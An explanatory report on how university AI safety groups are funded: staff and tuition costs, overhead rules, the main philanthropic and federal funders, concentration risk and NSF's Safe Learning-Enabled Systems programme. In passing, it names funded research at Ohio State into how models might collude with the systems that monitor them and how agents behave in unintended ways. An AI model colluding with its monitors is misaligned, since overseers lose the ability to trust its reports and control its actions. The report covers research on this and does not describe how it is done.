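# How university AI safety research is funded

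## What a university AI safety group costs and who pays

AI safety researchers study how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Their work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), robustness against unusual or hostile inputs, the evaluation of dangerous abilities, and oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check). AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities all do this research. At universities, it happens mostly in small groups, each led by a professor who must raise most of the group's running costs from outside the university.

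A university AI safety group spends most of its money on people. The professor is normally the principal investigator, the academic who leads a grant and is responsible for it. PhD students work under the professor and do much of the research while they train. The group may also include a postdoc (a researcher with a recent doctorate, on a fixed-term post) and a research engineer, who writes and maintains the code for training and testing models.

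The university already pays most or all of a professor's salary. US professors commonly hold nine-month appointments, and those who want to be paid for summer research charge those months to a grant. Stanford University's *Budgets and Budget Justifications* allows a professor's effort on a project to fall in the academic year, the summer or both. Stanford requires some effort from the professor on nearly every project, and the university covers the cost if the funder refuses to pay for it.

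Graduate students may be paid by the university or by an outside grant. At the University of Vermont's engineering and mathematics college, the college's own budget pays students who teach, and outside grants pay students who do the research those grants fund (*CEMS Graduate Support Details FY27*, 2026). A professor whose grant has run out can therefore sometimes keep a student by finding them a teaching post, though this leaves the student less time for research. Postdocs and engineers rarely have that option.

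### The vocabulary of research money

Direct costs are spending tied to one project, such as salaries, stipends, tuition and computing. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the university's shared costs, such as buildings and administration, which the university charges to a grant as a percentage. Each US university agrees on that percentage, its negotiated rate, with the federal government and applies it to only part of the direct costs, called the "modified total direct costs". Wake Forest University's *ORSP Process for Budgeting for a Graduate Student* excludes from that base equipment, graduate tuition, support for participants and the part of each subaward (money that the university passes on to another institution) above $25,000. British universities instead calculate a project's full economic cost, which includes its share of the university's running costs.

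Research funding comes on different terms. A gift comes without a contract for specified work and usually requires little reporting. A sponsored grant goes to the university for a stated project, with a budget, an end date and required reports. A contract is stricter, because the sponsor buys particular work and can hold the university to delivering it. A fellowship supports a person, usually a student or a postdoc, rather than a project.

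Soft money is time-limited outside funding that someone's job depends on, and most postdocs and research engineers are paid from it. A start-up package is money that a university gives a new professor to set up a group before grants arrive. An endowment is invested capital that can in principle support a post indefinitely, because the university spends only a small share of it, called the payout, each year.

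### A group that costs $600,000 a year

The budget below is an illustration, not an average of real groups. It describes a US group of six: a professor, three PhD students, a postdoc and an engineer. The salary lines include benefits such as health insurance, but the total excludes overhead.

| Line | Direct cost per year |
|---|---|
| Three PhD students at $80,000 each, of which $30,000 is tuition | $240,000 |
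| One postdoc | $90,000 |
| One research engineer | $140,000 |
| The professor's summer salary | $50,000 |
| Computing and access to AI models | $80,000 |
| **Total** | **$600,000** |

The student line is close to what a professor pays for a doctoral student at MIT. A doctoral research assistant there received $51,226 in 2025–26, according to MIT's *FAQ* on stipend levels, and MIT set the doctoral fellowship stipend for 2026–27 3% higher, at $52,764. Full tuition for 2026–27 is $66,720, according to Global Scholarships' *Cost of Studying Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, an outside guide for applicants. The professor's grant pays 45% of tuition, or about $30,000, under MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). The 2026–27 stipend and the grant's share of tuition total about $82,800.

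A student costs much less at some other universities. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) lists $50,588 for a PhD student in the engineering school, including tuition and insurance. Three such students would cost about $152,000, or about $88,000 less than in the example. Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets* lists $37,500 for the stipend alone in the College of Sciences for 2026–27.

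Tuition is the least predictable cost, because each university decides how much of it to charge to its own professors. According to Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026), from 2026–27 the university pays 75% of a research assistant's tuition on grants that carry the full overhead rate (outside the medical school), up from 55%, and 40% on other grants. The increase saves a lab about $8,500 for a typical assistant, which implies a tuition bill of roughly $42,500. The lab then pays about $10,600 per student on a full-overhead grant and about $25,500 on one with reduced overhead. For three students the difference is nearly $45,000 a year, so higher tuition charges offset part of what a foundation grant saves on overhead.

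Universities also differ on whether they charge tuition to start-up money. Wake Forest charges no tuition when a start-up package pays the student. MIT requires new start-up packages to budget for full tuition, but it still applies the subsidy to gifts the professor brings in.

UAB's figure for the postdoc is $71,233, a $56,400 salary plus $14,833 in benefits. At the same benefits rate, the example's $90,000 would cover a salary of about $71,000 plus benefits. That salary is within the $60,000–90,000 range for postdocs and senior research scientists in Teachers College, Columbia University's *Budgeting Guidelines*.

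The engineer's cost is harder to estimate, but the example's $140,000 is, if anything, low. The only published pay range found for grant-funded machine learning engineers at universities is $110,000–160,000. It comes from Granted AI's *AI Grant Budget Templates*, which is weak evidence because it is a vendor's blog. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses the rule of thumb that benefits add about 30% to a salary. By that rule, $140,000 covers a salary of about $108,000, just under the bottom of the range. Granted AI puts median total pay for a mid-level engineer in industry at $150,000–206,000.

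Summer salary depends on the professor's regular pay, so it has no standard rate. For a professor paid $180,000 over nine months, one summer month costs $20,000, and two months cost $50,000 with benefits at 25%.

Computing costs depend on the research. A group that studies small open models on university machines can spend far less than $80,000, and one that trains or tests large models can spend far more. Universities provide some computing. Under the wording of NC State's *Budget Justification* (2023), overhead covers a normal allotment of storage and computer time, and only use beyond that is a direct cost. AI safety work that uses commercial models or rented processors will usually go beyond the allotment.

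The group would cost about $107,000 less at UAB's rates for the students and the postdoc. The engineer and the computing would probably cost about the same anywhere, because companies dominate the market for both.

Costs also rise during a grant. Vermont advises professors to budget for stipends that grow 4% a year, and NC State's template allows for tuition growth of 10% a year. Stanford found that the cost of a research assistant on its sponsored projects rose about 45% between 2016 and 2026. If every cost in the example grew by 4% a year, a flat grant of $1.8 million over three years would fall about $73,000 short, which is most of the cost of one student for a year.

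### Kinds of funder

Most foundation awards to professors are in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Open Philanthropy (2022), now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research at Northeastern University on interpreting language models. In December 2024 it recommended a gift of $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building at the University of Texas at Austin (Longterm Wiki, *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*). Bau's award comes to about $281,000 a year and the Texas gift to $442,500. Neither alone would cover the example group's costs, even before overhead, so a group of that size needs two or three grants at once and a plan for when one ends.

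Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has offered larger awards, with $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability work in 2026 and $5 million or more in a broader call, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026). Ohio State's own professors had won smaller amounts from the foundation for AI safety: $500,000 for a team of three and $92,364 for another professor.

Government awards vary at least as much. At the small end, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seed grants of up to £200,000 for work on protecting societal systems (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

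A student on an outside fellowship often still costs the supervisor money. According to MIT's *External Fellowships AY2024 25* (2024), the electrical engineering and computer science department offers no top-up when a fellowship doesn't fully cover stipend, tuition or insurance. MIT guarantees a full top-up only for fellowships from the National Science Foundation and NASA. For other fellowships, the supervisor pays the difference from gifts, grants or discretionary funds.

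| Kind of funder | Typical award | Length | Overhead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | About $100,000 to $1 million; a few calls go to $5 million or more | Often two years | The foundation sets a limit, usually below the negotiated rate |
| Government | Up to £200,000 for an AISI seed grant; research agencies often give more | Often several years | Usually the negotiated rate in the US; part of full economic cost in the UK |
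| Company | Often tens of thousands of dollars, or computing credit | Often one year or a single payment | Little or none on most gifts; the university's usual rate on contracts |
| Fellowship programme | One person's stipend, with all or part of the tuition | One to four years or so | Usually little or none |
| The university itself | A start-up package, agreed at hiring | The first few years of the post | None |
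| Endowment donor | A small share of the capital each year | Permanent | Usually none on the payout |

The company, start-up and endowment rows describe common practice rather than a count of awards, since universities seldom publish those terms.

### How much money there is

The fullest recent count of philanthropic money is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026. Its entries add up to about $550 million given in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the money in both years, with $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from inside the organisation, supports the 2026 figure. It reports that staff expect about $1 billion in AI grantmaking that year from Good Ventures, their main funding partner.

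The method is to add up public figures and best guesses for each funder. Coefficient's 2025 figure counts only grants that it has made public, so the true figure may be higher. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 total is much less certain. Its $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, comes from doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. Its $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate of how much of $1 billion in planned giving will go to one cause. The count excludes government money and the companies' own research budgets.

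This figure also covers more than research, because Coefficient's AI programme pays for policy work and for training people to enter the field. Estimates for 2024 vary widely depending on what they count. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up grants for work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, mostly from the funders' own databases, and reaches $111.2 million. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, is roughly 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security, which implies $450–750 million for AI in the same year. For Open Philanthropy alone, the *Overview* counts $63.6 million for AI safety in 2024, while *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* finds $28 million in technical grants. The headline totals may therefore overstate the funding available to a professor for technical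 work.

Government spending has grown quickly, though it is unclear by how much. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset that runs from 2005 to June 2026, itemises about $764 million in grants. Its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 looks unreliable. The dataset lists about $177 million in grants from Open Philanthropy over the whole period, less than half of what the *Bulletin* counts for 2025 alone, so it is missing much of the recent philanthropy. Its largest government entry, about $159 million for AISI, is mostly the £100 million that launched a government body, not grants to outside researchers.

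No reliable estimate exists of the share of AI safety funding that goes to universities. The *Bulletin* lists funders but does not break down their giving by type of recipient. The *Genealogy* stores recipients only as free text, so splitting its totals by type would require recoding every grant. Even a complete list of AI safety grants would miss much university work, because professors also study robustness and interpretability with general computer science grants that don't mention safety. An early estimate, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, left out mainstream computer science because its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. The *Overview* cites a rough calculation that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as the funders linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind several of the field's main donors. But that calculation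 measures contribution rather than dollars received, and its result depends almost entirely on how much it discounts a very large body of neighbouring research for relevance.

That still leaves a wide range. If universities received a tenth of the *Bulletin*'s 2025 total, that would cover the direct costs of about 90 groups like the example, while a hundredth would cover about nine.

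## Philanthropic grants and who receives them

University groups usually get foundation grants through an open call, an invitation from the foundation's staff, the renewal of an earlier grant, or a regrantor (a person who has a budget from a donor and decides alone how to spend it). The university is normally the legal recipient, so a professor needs the research office's approval as well as the funder's.

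### How a grant reaches a group

Applicants to Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, which had a January 2026 deadline, first submitted an expression of interest, a short application used to decide who could submit a full proposal. According to *Request for Proposals*, a listing of the call with an AI-written summary, this form should take under an hour, and applicants typically hear back within three weeks. Grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants could expect little feedback because so many people applied.

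Universities add their own application steps. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) told science faculty about another Coefficient programme, which takes applications all year. A professor there must still notify the foundation relations office and file an intake form before the university's internal deadline. The programme's grants average around $300,000, and most decisions come within three months. But it funds "capacity-building", meaning courses, events, groups and media that bring people into the field, so it's a poor fit for a professor who needs to pay research staff.

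In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), staff had already talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and they began discussing a new centre with him after making AI risk a priority for 2016. They thought he was more focused on the risks that worried them than any other mainstream academic they knew of similar seniority.

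The grant grew out of conversations rather than a competition, but Russell still supplied much of what a proposal would contain. He had collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, a list of possible research topics (such as inferring human values from behaviour), an account of his other funding and a budget. He estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later. Unusually, the staff also recorded a forecast, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good.

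Grants made by invitation can now be approved much faster. Twelve days after its staff first spoke to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

When a group seeks to renew a grant, its record serves much of the purpose of a proposal. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a second large grant to the Berkeley centre, dated January 2021, of $11,955,246 over five years. Open Philanthropy revised the original amount to this figure in April 2024. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists a supplement of $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs, made between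 the two large grants.

The first grant was worth about $1.1 million a year, or 56–74% of what Russell had said the centre could spend in its first year. The renewal was worth about $2.4 million a year, roughly a third of the $7 million he had given as the centre's later budget.

Some of the centre's support did not go through the university. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit, $705,000 over two years for its work with the centre, including a year's pay for machine learning researchers BERI had hired. Open Philanthropy gave another $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to help run it. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* grant provided $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. These three grants bring the documented support for the centre from $17.7 million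 to about $20 million.

Regrantors make the smallest awards. Manifund, an online platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Applicants must describe their project in public and persuade one regrantor, and decisions can take as little as a few days. The average award, about $26,000, would pay for one of the example group's PhD students for four months. It could also cover a pilot study or a short burst of computing, but it is too small to hire a postdoc.

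### The main funders

Average grant size varies about thirtyfold between funders. Each average in the table is a funder's total divided by its number of grants. The averages cover different periods because the funders publish different information.

| Funder | Giving | Number of grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety only | $157 million in 2025 | Over 200 | Under $785,000 |
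| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025 | 89 | About $393,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science programme | $10 million, announced February 2025 | 27 | About $370,000 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | About $3.1 million up to December 2024 | 12 | About $260,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million since 2017 | Over 820 | About $42,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million in 2025 | 234 | About $26,000 |

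**Coefficient Giving** is by far the largest philanthropic funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety grants is a narrower figure that is more relevant to a professor. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, and attributes part of the increase to a detailed call for proposals. The outside estimate of $28 million for 2024, in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, was therefore too low or used a stricter definition.

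The same letter, from March 2026, said that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Six months later, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. The increase was good for grantees, but it shows that a funder's forecast can be an unreliable basis for a group's hiring plans.

**Schmidt Sciences** gives mainly to academics. Its 2025 programme funded work on methods for testing large language models. Recipients included Yoshua Bengio at Mila in Quebec, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The researchers also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. Two of the projects were at the University of Illinois, one on whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks and the other on a virtual environment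 for automatically attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses (Adams, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, 2025).

An average award of $370,000 would fund the example group for a little over seven months. The announcement doesn't list the amount each project received, so individual awards may have differed widely. By July 2025 the total had passed $10 million, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025), and the foundation had joined a UK government-led coalition to fund alignment research. The *Bulletin* guesses that the foundation will give $20 million to AI safety in 2026. Safety is one part of its AI programme, which also funds work that speeds AI up.

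**The Survival and Flourishing Fund** distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several recommenders assess the applicants, and a formal procedure called the S-process combines their judgements into a set of grants. The fund plans to give $20–40 million in 2026. Applications for that year's rounds closed between April and July, and results are due between September and November, so the fund is of little use to a professor whose grant ends in the summer. Many of Tallinn's stated priorities concern restrictions on AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and the certification of data centres. The priorities closest to ordinary computer science research are safety specifications and hardware-level controls.

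A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the same procedure but plans four rounds a year. The *Bulletin* forecasts that it will give $20 million in 2026, with initial money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Good Ventures) and others.

**The Cooperative AI Foundation** is small, but all 12 of the grants it had listed by December 2024 went to university researchers, who study how AI agents can cooperate with each other and with people. Awards ranged from £10,000 at University College London to $500,000 each at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). A £166,370 grant to Oxford paid for the first postdoc in a new lab and helped the lab grow faster. A $134,175 grant to MIT supported a contest to measure how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

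**The Future of Life Institute**, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, doesn't appear in the *Bulletin*'s table, so the field's totals leave it out. The clearest figure for its support of a university group dates from 2016, when Russell held about $340,000 from the institute.

**The Long-Term Future Fund** closed in August 2026. It had made grants of roughly $5,000–200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. *Closing the LTFF* says the managers had decided to step back, and that they closed the fund instead of handing it over because donors had trusted them in particular.

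EA Funds has opened the Transformative AI Fund as the successor to an earlier fund it housed. The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000, though it expects most grants to be smaller and is trying to raise more. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. These changes therefore affect students and postdocs seeking small first grants more than professors seeking large ones, even though total giving is rising steeply this year.

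### New money in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second- or third-largest funder in the field. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* in mid-2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme. AI model safety is one of the programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

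Zaremba named no recipients, so it is not yet clear how much money will reach universities. Professors do some of the work the OpenAI Foundation says it wants to support, which includes independent testing, industry standards and foundational research on preventing or detecting safety problems. A professor who tests OpenAI's models with this money would have to explain why the foundation's stake in the company doesn't compromise the results.

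Employees and investors who hold shares in AI companies may give far more. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of $37–100 billion a year. Both figures cover every cause, and donors haven't yet given the money. Still, AI safety would need only about 1.4% of $40 billion to match everything the *Bulletin* counts for 2025.

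Little of this money has yet appeared as university grants from named Anthropic shareholders. It's more likely to arrive through advisers and pooled funds, which already handle money for wealthy donors, so a professor may receive a new donor's money without dealing with the donor. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. Coefficient directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

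### Which universities receive the money

The table lists 13 awards: the Berkeley centre's three direct grants, the two awards to Northeastern and Texas described in the previous section, Ohio State's two awards from Schmidt Sciences, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's six dollar-denominated grants above $200,000.

| Date | University | Funder | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
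| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $200,000 | 2 years | The centre's students and postdocs |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Renewal, with more research and student training |
| 2021 | Carnegie Mellon | Cooperative AI Foundation | $500,000 | To 2025 | A new lab on the theory of cooperation between AI agents |
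| 2022 | Northeastern | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 | 2 years | Interpreting language models |
| 2023 | Washington and UC Berkeley | Cooperative AI Foundation | $450,000 | To 2025 | Cooperation and negotiation in language models |
| 2024 | Stanford | Cooperative AI Foundation | $500,000 | To 2025 | Modelling how people judge helping and hindering |
| 2024 | Harvard | Cooperative AI Foundation | $233,264 | To 2025 | Aligning AI with the values of a group |
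| 2024 | Michigan | Cooperative AI Foundation | $347,424 | To 2026 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are |
| 2024 | Washington | Cooperative AI Foundation | $293,574 | To 2026 | How cooperative norms emerge among agents |
| December 2024 | Texas at Austin | Open Philanthropy | $885,000 | 2 years | Safety research and field-building |
| By March 2026 | Ohio State | Schmidt Sciences | $500,000 | Not published | AI safety research by a team of three |
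| By March 2026 | Ohio State | Schmidt Sciences | $92,364 | Not published | Safety of language models while in use |

The awards total about $22.1 million, and Open Philanthropy gave 87% of it. Its three grants to the Berkeley centre make up 80% of the total and account for almost all of the concentration in the table. Of the remaining $4.4 million, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave 53%, Open Philanthropy 33% and Schmidt Sciences 14%.

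The table can't show how concentrated funding is across the field, because it mostly reflects who publishes details. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists its grants with amounts and dates, but most of the 27 Schmidt projects and the roughly 200 technical grants Coefficient made in 2025 are missing. The missing awards could be spread across many more universities or concentrated in a few.

A university without a famous safety centre can still attract several funders, as Ohio State has. Its professors have won over $800,000 from Coefficient, as well as the two Schmidt awards, for research on how AI systems generalise badly, how agents behave in unintended ways and how models might collude with the systems that monitor them. Coefficient supplied a little under 60% of the total. Ohio State also has staff who seek foundation funding and a database of more than 800 private funding opportunities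 for its faculty. A smaller university may have neither, in which case professors have to find funding calls themselves.

### Dependence on one funder

Across the whole field, Coefficient provided about 73% of the philanthropic money that the *Bulletin* counts for 2025. That share would fall to about 56% in 2026 based on the *Bulletin*'s figures, but this depends on its uncertain estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. If both gave the same amounts as in 2025, Coefficient's share would rise to about 80%.

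The Berkeley centre began in a similar position. In 2016 Russell had about $2.1 million from other funders: $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute; $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. The new grant made up 72% of the combined money. In practice the centre depended on it even more, because most of the older funding already had a use.

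Open Philanthropy staff knew of no other funder that would consider a large grant to the centre in the near future. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years, but the decision was months away and competition was intense. Open Philanthropy later renewed its grant for more than twice the original amount, and its long grants supported the centre for about a decade. Relying on one funder gave the centre more stability than most groups have, but only while that funder stayed interested.

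A group benefits more from having several funders when they are unlikely to leave at the same time. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of not renewing. If the example group gets its whole $600,000 from one funder, it has a 20% chance of losing everything. With three equal funders who decide independently, that chance drops below 1%, but the group has a 49% chance of losing at least one $200,000 grant. If it lost one grant, it would have to give up the engineer and most of the computing, but could keep the students and the postdoc.

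But if all three funders get their money from AI shares, they could cut their grants at the same time, and the risk of losing everything would rise back towards 20%. Stan makes this point about the field's independence, arguing that when the money for scrutinising AI companies depends on their value, a fall in that value also reduces the scrutiny. Money from new AI donors would make Coefficient less dominant but might not make university groups' funding much more secure.

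The field suddenly lost a large funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaking arm of FTX, funded by the exchange and its owners. Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign* reported that key executives of FTX's foundation had resigned and that the fund was preparing to wind down.

A collapse like this can hurt a university group in two ways. The group loses any instalments that the funder had promised but not paid, and it may have to return money it has already received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators try to recover some payments it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. Gifts are especially vulnerable to these claims because the company got nothing of commercial value in return. A group that had received $300,000 and spent $200,000 of it on salaries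 could face a claim for the full $300,000 with only $100,000 left. The university, as the legal recipient, would have to find the rest or negotiate. There is no good public tally of the university AI safety groups that lost Future Fund grants or faced repayment claims, so the cost to universities is unknown.

### Why funders make large grants to a few groups

Coefficient makes large grants mainly to save staff time. It calls staff time the main limit on its work, even though a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the staff member investigating it. Its largest AI safety grant, approved in 2026, was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Schmidt Sciences would need to make about 430 awards of its average size to give away as much.

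Coefficient Giving also argues that teams it trusts should have enough money for their most important work, including enough to pay for computing and competitive salaries. It expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money today worth more than money in two years. It accepts that this means turning down good proposals, and it doesn't think every organisation should grow.

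Alexander Berger, the chief executive, is more cautious in his letter. He describes a conflict between giving more to existing grantees and helping to create new ones, which takes much more work per dollar at first but can bring better results later. He also warns funders against believing they have all the answers and treating grantees almost as subcontractors. EA Funds defends small grants more strongly, arguing that every organisation now getting large grants once needed a small one first, and that open applications turn up projects no grantmaker would have thought to request.

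The staff-time argument convincingly explains why Coefficient behaves as it does. It is weaker evidence that the largest grants do the most good, because a grant can be quick to administer and still be a poor use of money. It also favours organisations that can spend tens of millions of dollars quickly, which a professor with three students can't do. Besides Resolution, Coefficient's examples of grantees that are scaling up are Redwood Research, a technical safety lab that received more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and received $68 million over three. The three awards total nearly $300 million, about 15 times the documented support for the Berkeley centre since 2016, and all of it goes to organisations outside universities.

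## Money from the US government

Federal agencies are the largest outside funders of research at US universities. They run open competitions, so professors can apply without knowing a grantmaker, and their awards usually pay the university's full negotiated overhead. But federal money comes slowly, and since 2025 agencies have been much more willing to cancel grants partway through.

### How a federal award works

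An agency publishes a solicitation, which sets out the topics, award sizes and deadlines. The university then submits a proposal on the professor's behalf. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the country's academic computer science. Under NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a solicitation for AI safety research, a programme officer usually gets reviews from three to ten outside experts. They judge each proposal on its intellectual merit and its broader impacts (its benefits to society). The programme officer considers their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. NSF tries to tell applicants the result within six months.

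After a favourable recommendation, NSF's grants staff still have to check the budget and the university's finances, and only a grants officer can commit the agency's money. A professor who hires a postdoc after an encouraging call from a programme officer, but before the award, does so at their own risk.

Once the grant begins, the university normally pays salaries and bills and claims the money back from the government. The professor sends NSF a report each year, then a final report and a public summary within 120 days of the grant's end. If a report is late, NSF delays later instalments and any other proposals from the same investigators.

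Because federal awards are paid by reimbursement, a cancellation is especially costly for a university. One year into a three-year award, the university has received nothing for the remaining two years. By contrast, a foundation that has paid a two-year gift in advance can't easily get it back, except in a bankruptcy like FTX's.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program in February 2023 in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It set application deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years. Applicants could seek a smaller "Foundation" award or a larger "Synergy" award.

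| | Foundation project | Synergy project |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total budget | $800,000 | $1.5 million |
| Longest duration | 3 years | 4 years |
| Planned awards per deadline | Up to 5 | Up to 4 |
| Yearly amount at the maximum size and length | About $267,000 | $375,000 |
| What that would buy in the example group | One student and the postdoc | Two students and the postdoc |

The last row assumes a 50% overhead rate on everything except tuition. At that rate, the whole example group would cost about $855,000 a year, so even a Synergy award would cover less than half of it.

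The programme covered any system with a machine learning component, from a self-driving car to a language model. Applicants had to define in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe. They also had to list the conditions under which that definition would hold, and propose and test a way to measure how well the system met the definition. For a delivery robot, the definition might be a maximum rate of collisions with pedestrians, and the conditions might include daylight and dry pavements. Synergy projects had to run experiments on a real system, not just a simulation.

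NSF accepted that researchers might be unable to check a system's behaviour on every possible input, and let them test it instead on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. Such testing is easier for a robot than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's users might type anything.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, whose planned total of $20 million may have included that grant. NSF managed the peer review and made the funding decisions. The two philanthropic partners could watch the process, read anonymous reviews and see the grantees' annual reports, but their employees couldn't take part in any proposal. The partnership let Open Philanthropy support many university groups without its own staff investigating each one, but it couldn't choose the grantees. The solicitation set no special limit on overhead.

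NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects at 15 institutions, an average of about $990,000 each. Those figures are close to what NSF planned for a single deadline, so they may not include the second round. Schmidt Sciences divided a similar sum among 27 projects. NSF has since archived the solicitation, and professors can no longer apply.

### What the programme bought

One of the 11 projects, CRASH at the University of Virginia, set out to stress-test software for self-driving vehicles. The researchers planned to generate rare but realistic situations in which a vehicle might fail, then improve the software so the failure wouldn't happen again. A fairly clear measure of the project's success is whether the improved software also fails less often in dangerous situations that the researchers didn't use to improve it.

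A Harvard project sought mathematical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT would behave as intended. This is closer to alignment research, and success is harder to judge because a correct proof may be of little practical use if it depends on assumptions that real models don't meet.

Harvard's project was one of only two that dealt mainly with generative AI. Another, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, concerned detecting data unlike a system's training data, which matters for almost any model. The other eight dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems and other forms of automated control. A funder mainly worried about advanced general-purpose AI would probably count only part of the $10.9 million as funding for its cause.

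NSF's announcement describes only what the researchers planned. A three-year award from the first deadline would end in late 2026 at the earliest, so many of the public summaries aren't due yet. Even good results wouldn't show how much the programme added, because safe reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error without letting it do damage) and testing self-driving cars were both active fields before 2023, and other grants might have paid for some of the same work.

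### Safety research and trustworthy AI

Federal agencies more often use the label "trustworthy AI", which covers privacy, fairness, security and accuracy as well as safety. SLES was narrower. NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. It welcomed work on interpretability, on monitoring for unexpected behaviour and on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective.

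NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although many AI safety researchers study hostile inputs. Even a single project can be hard to label. The stated goals of an SLES project at UCLA and the University of Illinois include assurance about a model's behaviour, less bias and discrimination, and alignment with human values. Some readers would call that AI safety and others fairness research. A funder can sort such projects better by asking what harm the researchers are trying to prevent and how they will measure it.

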